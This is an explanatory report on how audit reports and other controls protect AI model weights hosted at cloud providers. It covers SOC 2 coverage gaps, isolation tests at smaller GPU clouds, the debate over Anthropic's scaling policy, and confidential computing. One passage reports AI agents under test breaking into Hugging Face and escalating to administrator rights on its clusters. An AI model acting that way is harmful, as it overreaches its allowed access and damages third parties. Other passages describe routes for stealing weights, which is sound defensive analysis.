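| Google Cloud | 1 November 2025 to 31 October 2026 | 61 | 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2027 | Late April 2027 |

The auditor made Fernhill's opinion conditional on the provider's controls for the whole year, so the gap doesn't make the opinion wrong. But no auditor has yet concluded whether the condition held during those 92 days.

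Bridge letters cover this time. Microsoft issues one in the first week of each quarter for the previous three months, so its January 2027 letter should cover 1 October to 31 December 2026. AWS updates its letter monthly and describes it as running from "the date of the last issued SOC report" to the date of publication. If that means the date of issue in late November, the letter would omit about the first eight weeks after the audited period, so Fernhill should check the start date on the letter itself. Google Cloud issues no bridge letters for SOC 3 and refers customers to those for SOC 2.

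In a bridge letter, the provider's management typically states whether its controls have changed materially since the audited period. The letter helps if the provider has replaced its system for controlling access to hosts, because Fernhill can then ask about the replacement. It helps much less with failures that management hasn't noticed. If two engineers kept their access for nine days too long in November, management might sign the letter and learn of the failure only months later, when the auditor drew its sample the following spring.

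Fernhill's head of security should therefore read the provider's next report when it comes out in spring 2027, even though Fernhill's own report will be months old by then. If the new report shows a failure in November 2026, nobody will automatically tell the bank that relied on Fernhill's report.

AWS does publish one report that covers the calendar year, a SOC 1 report. AWS announced the report for January to December 2025 in *Winter 2025 SOC 1 report is now available*, and the 2026 edition should appear in late February 2027. It covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, so it contains no conclusion on the trust services criteria. It may still include tests of some of the same controls as a SOC 2 report, such as those on entry to data centers, and Fernhill could use those tests as supporting evidence for the last quarter.

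Fernhill could also move the end of its reporting year to 30 September. An AWS or Azure report would then cover the same twelve months, and Fernhill's auditor would only have to wait until November for it. This works less well for a developer with several hosts. OpenAI's latest report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. If OpenAI excludes its hosts, as is likely, the AWS and Azure reports available in the summer left April, May and June 2026 uncovered. Reports due in November 2026 should close that gap. Google Cloud's report for the year to 31 July 2026, which was due in late September, covers all of OpenAI's period except July 2025, which a customer would have to check in an earlier edition.

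### What the provider assumes about Fernhill

The provider's report has its own list of controls that the provider assumes its customers have in place, called complementary user entity controls (CUECs). According to Secureframe, AWS's SOC 2 report includes such a list. In its SOC 3 report, AWS refers readers to its website and customer agreement for customers' responsibilities. Microsoft's auditor doesn't make its opinion on Azure conditional on customers' controls, but it restricts the report to readers who understand customers' responsibilities.

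These assumptions matter because a thief can steal the weights even when the provider's control works perfectly. According to AWS, its key service is designed so that nobody can see a customer's master key, and it uses the key only for authorized requests. But Fernhill decides who is authorized. If one of its engineers mistakenly gives every account in the company permission to use the key, the service will decrypt the weights for an intruder who has stolen an intern's password. The provider's auditor would find no failure, because the key service correctly applied the permissions Fernhill had set.

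Each report therefore depends on the other. A reader with both has to check that the provider's auditor tested the controls Fernhill assumes the provider has, and that Fernhill's auditor tested those the provider assumes its customers have. If one company assumes a control that the other never lists as its own, neither auditor tests it.

Logging is a likely example. AWS records every request to its key service, but a customer can see those records only after turning on another service, CloudTrail, in its own account. Suppose Fernhill reads that AWS logs all use of keys, so it neither turns on CloudTrail nor lists a logging control of its own. AWS's auditor can confirm that the service produces records, and Fernhill's auditor has no logging control to test. Both reports could be clean, and Fernhill would have no record to consult after a theft. The Fernhill described earlier avoids this because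 it reviews its key log itself.

Accelerators could cause a similar problem. Fixing a flaw in a chip may require both new firmware, which the provider installs, and a new driver, the software inside Fernhill's virtual machine that operates the chip. The provider can update the firmware on time while Fernhill runs the old driver for months. If the provider's report leaves updates inside virtual machines to customers, as is usual, Fernhill is responsible for updating the driver. But a Fernhill engineer who thinks of accelerators as the provider's equipment may never add the driver to the patching list.

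To catch such cases, Fernhill can copy the provider's CUECs into a table and write beside each one the Fernhill control that satisfies it, the person responsible and the date the control was last tested. If a CUEC has no control or person listed, nobody has taken responsibility for it. The bank can make the same comparison if it has both reports.

### When the provider sells the model itself

Some customers reach a model through a cloud provider's own service. AWS describes Amazon Bedrock as a managed service that offers foundation models (its term for large general-purpose AI models) from Amazon and other AI companies. If Fernhill licensed its model to a provider for a service like this, the bank would sign a contract with the provider and send its documents there, and a second copy of Fernhill's weights would run on machines managed entirely by the provider.

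The relevant report for the bank's documents is the provider's, because the provider is now the service organization. Fernhill's auditor has no reason to examine a service that Fernhill doesn't run. AWS included Bedrock in its 2024 SOC 3 report, and Google Cloud lists "Generative AI on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform" among its services in scope.

AWS's 2024 report is less clear about model weights. It states that the models offered on Bedrock "are not included in the design of the controls described in this SOC report". This could mean that AWS's controls don't address how a model was built or what it outputs, while the controls over Bedrock's storage and machines protect the model's files like any others. It could also mean that AWS designed none of these controls with the weights in mind. The first reading seems more natural, because AWS has no good reason to leave some of the files on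 its own machines unprotected. But a developer that wants assurance about its weights can't rely on such an ambiguous sentence.

AWS's commitments in the report also may not cover the copy of the weights that Fernhill supplies so that AWS can sell access to it. The commitments largely concern customer content, which AWS defines as material that a customer transfers to it for processing, storage or hosting in connection with that customer's account. Weights that Fernhill keeps in a storage account it rents fit this definition, but the supplied copy may not. An auditor judges AWS's controls against its commitments to customers, and Fernhill may not be a customer for that copy.

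The developer's own report is unlikely to answer this question. According to their published scopes, Anthropic's SOC 2 report covers Claude for Enterprise and the Claude Developer Platform, and OpenAI's covers its business products and API Platform. Neither scope includes a copy of the model in a cloud provider's catalog. Based on the public evidence, the provider's report covers the service that runs this copy of the weights, but no report clearly covers the protection of the weights on the developer's behalf.

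Fernhill can at least state in its system description whether its boundary includes the licensed copy. If the boundary includes it, the list of eight assumed controls needs changes. Fernhill sets the permissions for using the key to the copy in its own storage, but the provider may choose which of its engineers and programs can decrypt the licensed copy. The fifth control, that the provider enforces the permissions Fernhill sets, would then have to become an assumption that the provider sets them properly.

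## Listing what no auditor has examined

A developer that matches its assumed controls against the provider's report will find no test for some of them. Other controls will appear in neither company's documents, so comparing the documents can't reveal them. Fernhill, the invented developer with eight assumed controls, needs to list both kinds because the safety of its weights depends on them and no auditor has checked them.

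### Sorting the eight entries

A control at the provider is *examined* if the provider's auditor tested it and reported the result, as with wiping disks before another customer gets them. It is an *untested assumption* if Fernhill has listed it but no auditor has tested it, which is probably the case for clearing an accelerator's memory between customers. It is *unlisted* if neither company has written it down, which is likely the case for whatever would stop a technician with a valid badge from attaching a probe to a running machine.

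Most of Fernhill's entries split between these classes. The table is an estimate based on the assumptions that the controls AWS describes in its public 2024 report are typical and that a full SOC 2 report adds tests for the buildings, staff access, host software and monitoring.

| Entry | Examined | Untested assumption | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical entry | Who may enter, and the removal of old badges | The same controls at a building that opened after the last report period | What an authorized person does to a running machine |
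| 2. Destruction of media | Wiping and destruction of disks | Nothing specific | Disks at a training site outside Fernhill's system boundary |
| 3. Isolation between customers | Memory and processors on shared hosts | Accelerators, and clearing them between customers | Isolation at a smaller cloud the provider rents from, if neither company mentions it |
| 4. Provider staff's access to hosts | Approval, review and removal of engineers' rights | Access through the separate management controllers built into servers | An executive who orders staff to bypass the rules |
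| 5. Encryption keys | The key hardware and the lack of tools for extracting keys | Nothing specific | The weights once the key has decrypted them |
| 6. Changes to host software and firmware | Host software | Accelerator firmware | The accelerator's driver, if each company leaves it to the other |
| 7. Monitoring | Alerts from hosts, and their investigation | Signs of tampering with accelerators | A theft by the people who run the monitoring |
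| 8. Notice of incidents | The procedure for notifying customers | A fixed deadline | Notice of a theft that the provider's own managers arranged |

The "examined" column also applies only up to a certain date. If Fernhill's provider is AWS or Azure, everything in that column is an untested assumption for the last 92 days of 2026, until the provider's next report comes out.

To find unlisted controls, Fernhill has to follow the weights through the storage service, the key service, the virtual machine, the chip and the building, and ask at each point who could copy them, including people who are allowed to be there. A developer's own list is a poor starting point. METR's assumptions about AWS covered only guarded buildings and destroyed disks, so a reader who checked only those two items would never ask about the host software.

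Some unlisted controls don't belong to any of the eight entries, such as the controls over a copy of the model that Fernhill licenses to a provider's own model service.

### Why two clean reports are not one opinion

Suppose both auditors issue unqualified opinions. Each has judged controls against its own client's commitments. Anyone who concludes from this that Fernhill's weights are protected is also assuming that controls good enough for the provider's commitments are good enough for Fernhill's, an assumption neither auditor has examined.

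The step can fail even if both auditors did careful work. In the earlier example, two engineers kept their access to hosts for nine days too long. The provider's auditor might reasonably call that exception minor, because the provider makes general promises to a very large number of customers. Fernhill lets only named staff and its own software access the weights, so nine extra days of access to a host that holds them could matter a great deal.

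Sampling causes a similar problem. Suppose 500 of a provider's 100,000 hosts carry a new accelerator and have their own update process, and the auditor picks 40 hosts at random. The chance that the sample misses all 500 is 0.995 to the power of 40, or about 82%. The auditor's conclusion about hosts in general could still be sound, but it would provide almost no evidence about the machines that hold Fernhill's weights. Auditors can avoid this by sampling each type of host separately, and the test descriptions in section four may show whether they did.

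For an inclusive report, one auditor would test both companies' controls against Fernhill's commitments, which is the missing step. The report would not help with unlisted controls, because an auditor who works from management's description of the system can easily miss a risk management never thought of.

### Isolation tests at 25 smaller clouds

Outsiders have tested the isolation between customers on rented accelerators. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, rates companies that rent out accelerators, including neoclouds, which are newer providers such as CoreWeave whose main business is AI computing. Between April and July 2026, 25 providers gave the firm 32 clusters for extensive testing. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the findings.

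The testers worked from the position of a customer. They compared software versions with the minimums in public security bulletins and checked how each provider had configured networks, storage and dashboards. They looked only for weaknesses that were already public, some of them more than three years old, and sometimes built a working attack to demonstrate one. They reported their findings to the providers and gave them 90 days to make repairs before publishing.

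In the worst case, a provider ran several customers' work on shared machines under one control system, against the software maker's advice. The software was more than two years out of date, and a service that manages each machine was reachable from the internet. The testers found three possible ways to steal another customer's credentials and run code in its environment. They built one in an afternoon and used it against a second account of their own. A company that serves AI models to the public was a customer on the same machines. The provider took a few months to fix the problem.

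At another provider, the dashboard that showed customers their own usage relied on a key that gave read access to every customer's logs and metrics, including those of banks and a large country's intelligence agency. The testers could see project names and how busy each accelerator was. This is much less revealing than a copy of a model, but it would help an attacker choose a target.

Two providers had misconfigured InfiniBand, the fast network that links accelerator servers. Its partition keys determine which machines can reach each other. At one provider, the default partition was still active, and the testers could list 532 host names and endpoints, including some that belonged to other customers. At the other, the testers could see 80 machines, but their own four could not reach each other.

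The testers also looked at a type of network card found in many AI servers, which contains a small computer with its own operating system. The provider often uses the card to keep customers separate. On at least one host, a customer could reach that computer. Any changes a customer makes there remain after the provider wipes the host's disk for the next customer. Fernhill's third entry assumes that the provider clears hardware between customers, so a reader checking it should look for a test that includes the network card.

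These results don't transfer directly to the hyperscalers. Azure is the only one whose test results Nanos and colleagues discuss, and they report only version checks for it. Azure passed several and failed one because of an old Nvidia driver, which is a weakness, but they reported no break-in. The worst flaws came from designs in which a single mistake exposed every customer, and a hyperscaler with dedicated security staff and several layers of separation is less likely to have such a design. The sample also consists of providers that agreed to lend a cluster, and one of them blamed its errors on the rush to get the machines ready. Nanos and colleagues don't give a failure rate for the 25.

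They also don't match the flaws to the providers' SOC 2 reports, so the article doesn't show whether an auditor had given a clean opinion on any provider at fault. According to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*, some of the lowest-rated companies in SemiAnalysis's earlier ratings lacked a SOC 2 report or rented from hosts without one.

Large AI developers have protections that ordinary customers lack. Nanos and colleagues report that these developers usually rent whole machines and generally give the neocloud's staff read-only access to the systems on them. No other customer then shares the host, but the developer may still share a network with other customers and receive a network card that the previous customer used.

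The findings can still affect a developer that uses only hyperscalers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are all on the article's list of companies that rent accelerators from neoclouds. If a hyperscaler ran Fernhill's model on rented accelerators, the security of the weights would depend on isolation at a company Fernhill had never assessed.

### Provider staff and weights in memory

The SemiAnalysis testers mostly checked whether one customer could reach another, but one finding was about the provider itself. The provider confirmed that its own key gave it full administrative rights, without a password, on every machine in one cluster. Anyone at the provider who could use or steal that key could have controlled all of those machines.

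The controls in Fernhill's first and fourth entries limit who can enter the building and who can administer hosts. They keep out people who have no reason to be there, but they protect much less against people whose jobs put them next to a machine with unencrypted weights in its memory.

A technician with a valid badge opens servers to replace failed parts. Copying the weights from a running machine would take special equipment and some undisturbed time. The model's size also makes theft harder, because a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which has to be spread over several accelerators, and the thief needs every piece. The provider's auditor would typically check that the technician's badge was valid and that someone had reviewed it, but would have no reason to find out what a probe on the memory could read.

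An administrator maintains host software remotely and may never visit the data center. Some providers design their hosts so that even administrators cannot read a virtual machine's memory. An auditor can test whether the provider grants and removes administrative rights properly, but a reader also needs to know what the most powerful of those rights allows.

An executive can bypass access controls without a badge or login, because other people will act on the executive's instructions. Requiring a second person's approval works poorly when both people take orders from the same manager. Auditors acknowledge this limit in the SOC 2 opinion, which normally includes a paragraph on inherent limitations, including the possibility that people will get around controls.

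Suppliers' staff sometimes misuse their access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms that work for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. They used the models, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, for things outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks, and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, and none of them worked for a cloud provider.

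### The dispute over Anthropic's policy

The most detailed public argument about cloud hosts' staff stealing model weights concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, required models with certain dangerous capabilities to meet a set of protections called the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard.

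*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* is a November 2025 post by Oliver Habryka on LessWrong, the online forum he runs. His four-premise argument starts from the principle that an AI company's model weights are at most as secure as the computers it rents.

Habryka's first premise is that Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal its weights, and listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers. He concludes that this includes any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host the weights.

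Two exclusions in the policy could overturn that conclusion. One covers about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop novel attacks. Habryka replies that a host's own team would not need a novel attack, and that if Amazon and Google counted, the number of such groups would be well above ten. The other covers "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Habryka takes "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors.

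Next, he argues that the weights are in many ordinary data centers across all three companies. He infers this from the number of cloud regions where customers can use Claude, Anthropic's model. The inference is sound for Amazon and Google, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. Anthropic's list of subprocessors now names all three as hosts.

The third premise is that a team with a senior executive's support would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The team might alter an entry log or direct a new virtual machine to hardware it had prepared. Habryka thinks Anthropic probably has neither its own cameras in these buildings nor entry logs that the host could not falsify. He doesn't claim to have seen the contracts.

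Finally, he argues that a competent team with such access could extract the weights without too much difficulty. His main evidence is an Anthropic paper on what hosts would have to do to protect data in use. He writes that most of those measures were not standard practice in data centers. This is reasonable evidence about the industry but weaker evidence about Anthropic's machines, since a customer of its size may have negotiated special arrangements.

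Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud, and has made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

It matters which protections Clinton meant. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still lists the ASL-3 security controls the company planned in October 2024, including approval by more than one person for access to weights, hardware login devices, fake weights as bait for intruders and regular audits of its cloud settings. Anthropic can apply nearly all of these inside its own cloud accounts, but none of them governs a host's technicians or executives. Clinton's statement could therefore be true without answering Habryka's third and fourth premises. Habryka reports that Clinton later pointed him to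 the exclusion of sophisticated insiders.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied in the same thread that the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He cited the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic had widened in May 2025, and argued that people with authorized access at a partner company naturally count as "insiders". He said that the policy at this capability level was mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and that security that stops most opportunistic thieves is enough to contain that threat. He also doubted that the hosts have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve a theft.

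Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partners had authorized access to weights. He explained that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people authorized to access the weights themselves, and said he wasn't sure why the policy referred to the systems that process the weights.

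Under that clarification, a data center manager who can reach the machines but isn't authorized to access the weights would not be a sophisticated insider in Karnofsky's sense, so the exclusion would not apply. Karnofsky accepted this. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people too, but said that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic was highly protected against them. The two still differed on what "insider" means, but their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether people with physical access at a host can get the weights out.

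Another commenter argued that they can't, because AWS built the system beneath its virtual machines so that no employee, however senior, can reach customers' data. He added that the security consultancy NCC Group had found no gap in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He believed that a mildly sophisticated team could read the weights from a typical rack running Anthropic's model. Both could be right, because the commenter described systems that resist individual operators, while Habryka meant a team with tools, time and a manager's protection.

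Habryka also guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft has an espionage team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

He defended the second guess by imagining a company where 30% of the share price depends on having the best model, stealing a rival's weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the risk of being caught is 10%. The expected gain is then 3% of the company's value, so the theft would pay unless being caught cost more than 30% of it. Max Hodak, an entrepreneur arguing with him on Twitter, objected that the theft would almost certainly be a felony and that executives facing prison don't make such calculations. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers committed emissions fraud for a smaller gain.

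Habryka has the stronger case on the wording of version 2.2, since Anthropic named corporate espionage teams without exempting its hosts. But nobody in the thread produced an example of a cloud provider stealing from a customer in this way, which makes Karnofsky's case stronger on likelihood. Neither side had published evidence on whether the extraction would work at Anthropic's hosts. A SOC 2 report on AWS or Azure would be unlikely to settle that question, because the auditor tests whether the provider follows its access rules.

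### Version 3 and RAND's security levels

Habryka suggested that Anthropic change the policy to exempt the major hosts openly, use another word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky promised to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version. He also said that so much specific detail was unlikely to be a good idea.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February. The current edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dates from 8 July, and its change log records no change to security commitments in between. Anthropic removed the list of attackers instead of adopting any of the three repairs, and the policy no longer mentions corporate espionage teams, cloud providers or compute providers. The closest the policy comes to a rule about hosts is that a designated officer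 reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it.

Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers show that weight theft won't make individuals and relatively small teams much more dangerous. This fits Karnofsky's account of the threat. It also makes it much harder for a critic to show which sentence of the policy Anthropic had broken if a host's executive stole the weights.

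For more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic refers to the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND. Each level is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organized criminals and insiders |
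| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking services |
| SL5 | Those services' top-priority operations |

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 once models can replace scarce experts in developing new chemical and biological weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following this recommendation alone.

At the second of those thresholds, Anthropic also wants developers to restrict what their own staff can do, including the chief executive. Zvi welcomed this in the blog commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The restriction would not cover the cloud host's executives, who could at most count among the outside attackers.

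Anthropic also writes that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. The cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models too. Until such a regime exists, the recommendation seems to leave open the possibility that a host is a threat to a rival whose weights it holds. This is an inference from a passage about competitors, and Anthropic does not apply it to hosting.

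Anthropic has added some outside checks, but they don't replace an auditor inspecting the host's building. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. Outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic chooses these reviewers mainly for their experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, although it may give different sections to different specialists. A separate outside review, done roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but not how well its protections work.

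### Which attackers the gaps matter for

Attackers at RAND's lowest two levels, amateurs and opportunists, usually look for a leaked password or an open storage folder, and Fernhill's own auditor tests the controls against both. The untested assumptions at a hyperscaler matter little against these attackers, because they would first have to get past several layers that other auditors have tested.

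That is less true at a badly run neocloud, where publicly known flaws may be enough. Nanos and colleagues argue that freely available AI models now make it easy to turn a flaw's public description into a working attack. Most of the statistics they checked on newly disclosed flaws showed no clear change. Still, one attack took them only an afternoon, so it does not require a criminal syndicate.

AI agents can also attack on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents uploaded files that made one of Hugging Face's services run their code, and 13 hours later they had administrator rights on several of the company's clusters. They started with only the access of a customer who uploads a dataset. A developer that accepts users' files on the same cluster that holds its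 weights should consider this route from uploaded file to administrator rights when it looks for unlisted controls.

Untested assumptions matter most against organized criminals and industrial spies, who have money and patience. If a provider failed to clear accelerators properly, such a group could repeatedly rent machines in the regions a developer uses and search them for data left by the previous customer. It would need no accomplice and would break none of the staff-access rules that the provider's auditor tests. Bribing a technician takes about the same level of capability, but the audited controls on entry and monitoring offer some protection against that, especially if the technician has to work alone and in view of a camera.

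Unlisted controls matter more when the attacker is a state hacking service. A service determined to get a particular model could recruit one of the host's engineers, or tamper with a network card before it reaches the building. SOC 2 criteria are written for companies of all kinds, and a company can meet them without being able to resist such an attacker. A clean pair of reports is therefore little evidence of SL4, even if each of Fernhill's eight entries has a matching test.

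RAND's scale has no obvious place for a host acting on its own executives' orders. The scale ranks attackers largely by their skill and resources, and a host may have only a small team for such work. But the host already owns the building and the machines that a state intelligence service might spend years trying to reach.

How much that matters depends on what a developer is worried about. If it is worried about terrorists obtaining the model, a large American company is unlikely to steal it and even less likely to pass it on to them, so Anthropic can reasonably rank the risk low. If it is worried about competitors, the companies hosting the model are among those with the most to gain from stealing it. Fernhill requires that only its named staff and its own software can access the weights, so any theft would violate that requirement, even if the thief meant no harm.

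## Obtaining assurance over the excluded part

A developer that finds gaps in its provider's report can have someone examine the controls the report omits, or it can change its system so that it depends on fewer of them. Fernhill, the invented developer, needs the provider's cooperation for most examinations but can make some of the technical changes alone.

### An inclusive examination of selected hosts

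Fernhill could ask its provider to join an inclusive examination that covers only the machines holding its weights. The provider's management would have to sign an assertion, as for any inclusive report, but the assertion would cover a few dozen hosts instead of a hundred thousand. Fernhill's auditor could then check every host instead of drawing a sample that might miss the newest accelerators.

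This only works if the hosts stay the same. On an ordinary cloud, the provider can start a virtual machine on any suitable host in the region and restart it on another when hardware fails, so a list of hosts from January could be wrong by March. Fernhill would first have to rent dedicated hosts or persuade the provider to reserve a pool of machines for it.

The scope could also cause trouble, because under the rules described earlier, management chooses a method for each supplier. If Fernhill includes the provider's cluster but excludes the provider's storage and key services, it uses both methods for one supplier, and its auditor would have to agree to that. The description would need to state clearly which services are included and which are excluded, because a customer who sees the provider listed as included might assume that the storage is too.

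The provider could instead ask its own auditor for a separate report on the cluster, as Google Cloud and AWS already do for some services. A smaller request is an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which an accountant performs tests the parties have chosen and reports the findings without giving an opinion. For example, Fernhill might ask the accountant to pick 40 accelerators that changed customers during the quarter and look for evidence that the provider cleared each one. Fernhill would have to judge the findings itself, but would have evidence on a control that the auditor probably doesn't test for the provider's main report.

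Even a full inclusive examination would not cover copies of the weights on other machines, and it would do little to stop a senior manager from ordering staff to ignore the rules. The examination's price is hard to estimate because the contracts are confidential, but Fernhill would probably pay for the auditor's extra work and some of the provider's time. Fernhill's weak bargaining power is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the price, because it rents only twenty virtual machines.

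### A contractual right to inspect

Fernhill could also negotiate a right to inspect the provider, or to appoint an assessor to do so. The two companies can agree on whatever terms they like, so the assessor doesn't have to be an accountant, follow the trust services criteria or produce a report for customers. Fernhill can send a hardware engineer who can recognize a tampered server.

Hyperscalers generally prefer to give customers audit reports rather than access, for the same reasons that they avoid inclusive examinations, but regulated customers have more leverage. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on financial firms' use of technology, has applied since January 2025. It requires a bank's contract with a technology supplier to include rights of access, inspection and audit if the supplier supports a critical or important function. If a European bank used Fernhill's model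 for such a function, it would have to demand these rights from Fernhill. Fernhill would then need matching rights from its cloud provider to give the bank access to the provider's buildings.

How useful the right is depends on its wording. A clause that allows "a reasonable review of security documentation" may get Fernhill the SOC 2 report it already has. A stronger clause would name the sites, limit the notice period and let the assessor read entry records and talk to technicians. It could also permit a technical test, in which the assessor opens two customer accounts and tries to reach one from the other. SemiAnalysis's testers found serious flaws at smaller clouds this way.

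An inspection shows the site on one day, usually a day the provider has prepared for. The assessor might confirm that every server in a row is locked without learning whether they stay locked the following month. Other customers' confidentiality also limits what the provider can show. Fernhill's auditor can treat the assessor's report as evidence that Fernhill monitors its provider, but the controls covered in the report would remain outside the auditor's opinion.

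A right to inspect gives a customer no evidence unless the customer uses it, although the possibility of an inspection may encourage the provider to be careful. Fernhill would pay for the assessor's time and travel, and perhaps for the time of the provider's staff. If Fernhill and other customers of the same provider appointed one assessor, they could share the cost, and the provider would have fewer visits.

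### Inherited controls under FedRAMP

The US government handles the same division of responsibility through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which authorizes cloud services for federal agencies. Its requirements come from a catalog of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A service that runs on an authorized cloud can inherit some of the cloud's controls, relying on the cloud's authorization for them.

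The cloud provider supplies a customer responsibility matrix that assigns each control to the provider, the customer or both. For Fernhill, the provider would be responsible for physical access, and Fernhill would be responsible for its own engineers' accounts. The two would share responsibility for encryption keys, and the matrix would describe each company's part. An independent assessor then tests the service's own controls but doesn't retest those inherited from the provider.

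This arrangement resembles a carve-out but reduces the risk that both companies omit the same control. That can happen under SOC 2 because each company writes its own controls, as in the earlier example of the missing key log. With a shared catalog, a completed matrix has to show who is responsible for the logging control. Fernhill can ask for its provider's matrix and use it this way without seeking a FedRAMP authorization, though this takes some staff time. It doesn't need to negotiate, because the provider has already written the matrix for its government customers.

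The matrix assigns only controls that are in the catalog. The catalog includes a general requirement to prevent one user's information from reaching another through shared resources. That requirement could cover an accelerator's memory, but the matrix doesn't show whether an assessor tested it on an accelerator. A provider's authorization also covers only particular services and regions, and some providers run separate regions for government work. If Fernhill keeps a copy of its weights in Singapore, the authorization may not cover the data center that holds it.

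FedRAMP ranks systems by the harm a failure could do to the government's information and operations. A stolen model could also hurt people unconnected with the agency using it, which the ranking was not meant to measure. FedRAMP's incident-reporting deadlines also serve the agencies, so a commercial customer such as Fernhill still needs a deadline in its own contract.

### A review of the whole developer

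Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose auditing the most advanced AI developers as whole companies. They warn that an auditor can be right about one component and still mislead readers about the company. For example, a developer may protect its public product well but leave its training machines and stored weights much more exposed. Published SOC 2 scopes that list only products leave customers unsure whether the rest of the company is as well protected.

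The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover a developer's models and systems, its governance and the computing hardware it has access to, which seems to include rented machines. They note that physical access to the hardware could be a weakness in protecting the model weights. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor examines and how much it takes on trust.

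| Level | Duration | Access most relevant to a cloud host | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Mainly the developer's written statements | Achievable | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Security documents, records of computing use, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision at the developer | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
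| AAL-4 | Continuous | Short-notice inspections of facilities, and tests of hardware for tampering | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

They call the cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assume large investments. Some of the co-authors work for organizations that test AI models or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have both expertise in running audits and an interest in a market for them.

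A developer can give its auditor access to everything it owns, but not to a hyperscaler's data center. An auditor at AAL-3 could demand Fernhill's provider contract, monitoring records and incident correspondence. To inspect the data center at AAL-4, the auditor would also need the provider's agreement. Brundage and colleagues expect that AAL-4 will probably require government involvement, and a government, unlike a customer, could compel a provider to allow the inspection.

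The levels also focus on whether the audited company is deceiving its auditor. If a host misled Fernhill, Fernhill could unknowingly pass false information to its auditor. The auditor would need evidence from the host to notice. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading developers, but neither level provides much of this evidence.

The AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity examination has the same limit, because management is responsible for outsourced controls but still has to get evidence about them from the supplier.

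### Holding the keys and checking the machine

Fernhill can reduce its reliance on the provider by keeping the encryption key for its model weights outside the provider's systems, but it must still release the key to a machine that the provider controls whenever the model runs. Before releasing the key, Fernhill needs to know what software the machine is running and who else can read its memory.

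Confidential computing provides this check. The computer runs the program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the processor isolates from everything else, including the provider's host software. The hardware can also produce a signed record of the code it has loaded, and checking that record from elsewhere is called remote attestation. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic set out how to use both to run AI models in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). For Fernhill, the process would typically go like this:

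1. Fernhill reviews its serving software and records a measurement of it, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. It encrypts the weights, uploads the encrypted file and gives the key to a key broker, a program that it runs outside the provider's control.
3. The provider starts Fernhill's virtual machine inside the protected environment, and the hardware measures the software as it loads.
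4. The machine asks the broker for the key, and the broker sends back a challenge that works only once, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the challenge and the measurement. If the accelerator supports confidential computing, it supplies its own report.
6. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to the chip manufacturers, that no manufacturer has revoked them, and that the measurement matches the approved software. If any check fails, the broker keeps the key.
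7. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the key so that only this machine can open it. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the accelerator over an encrypted connection.

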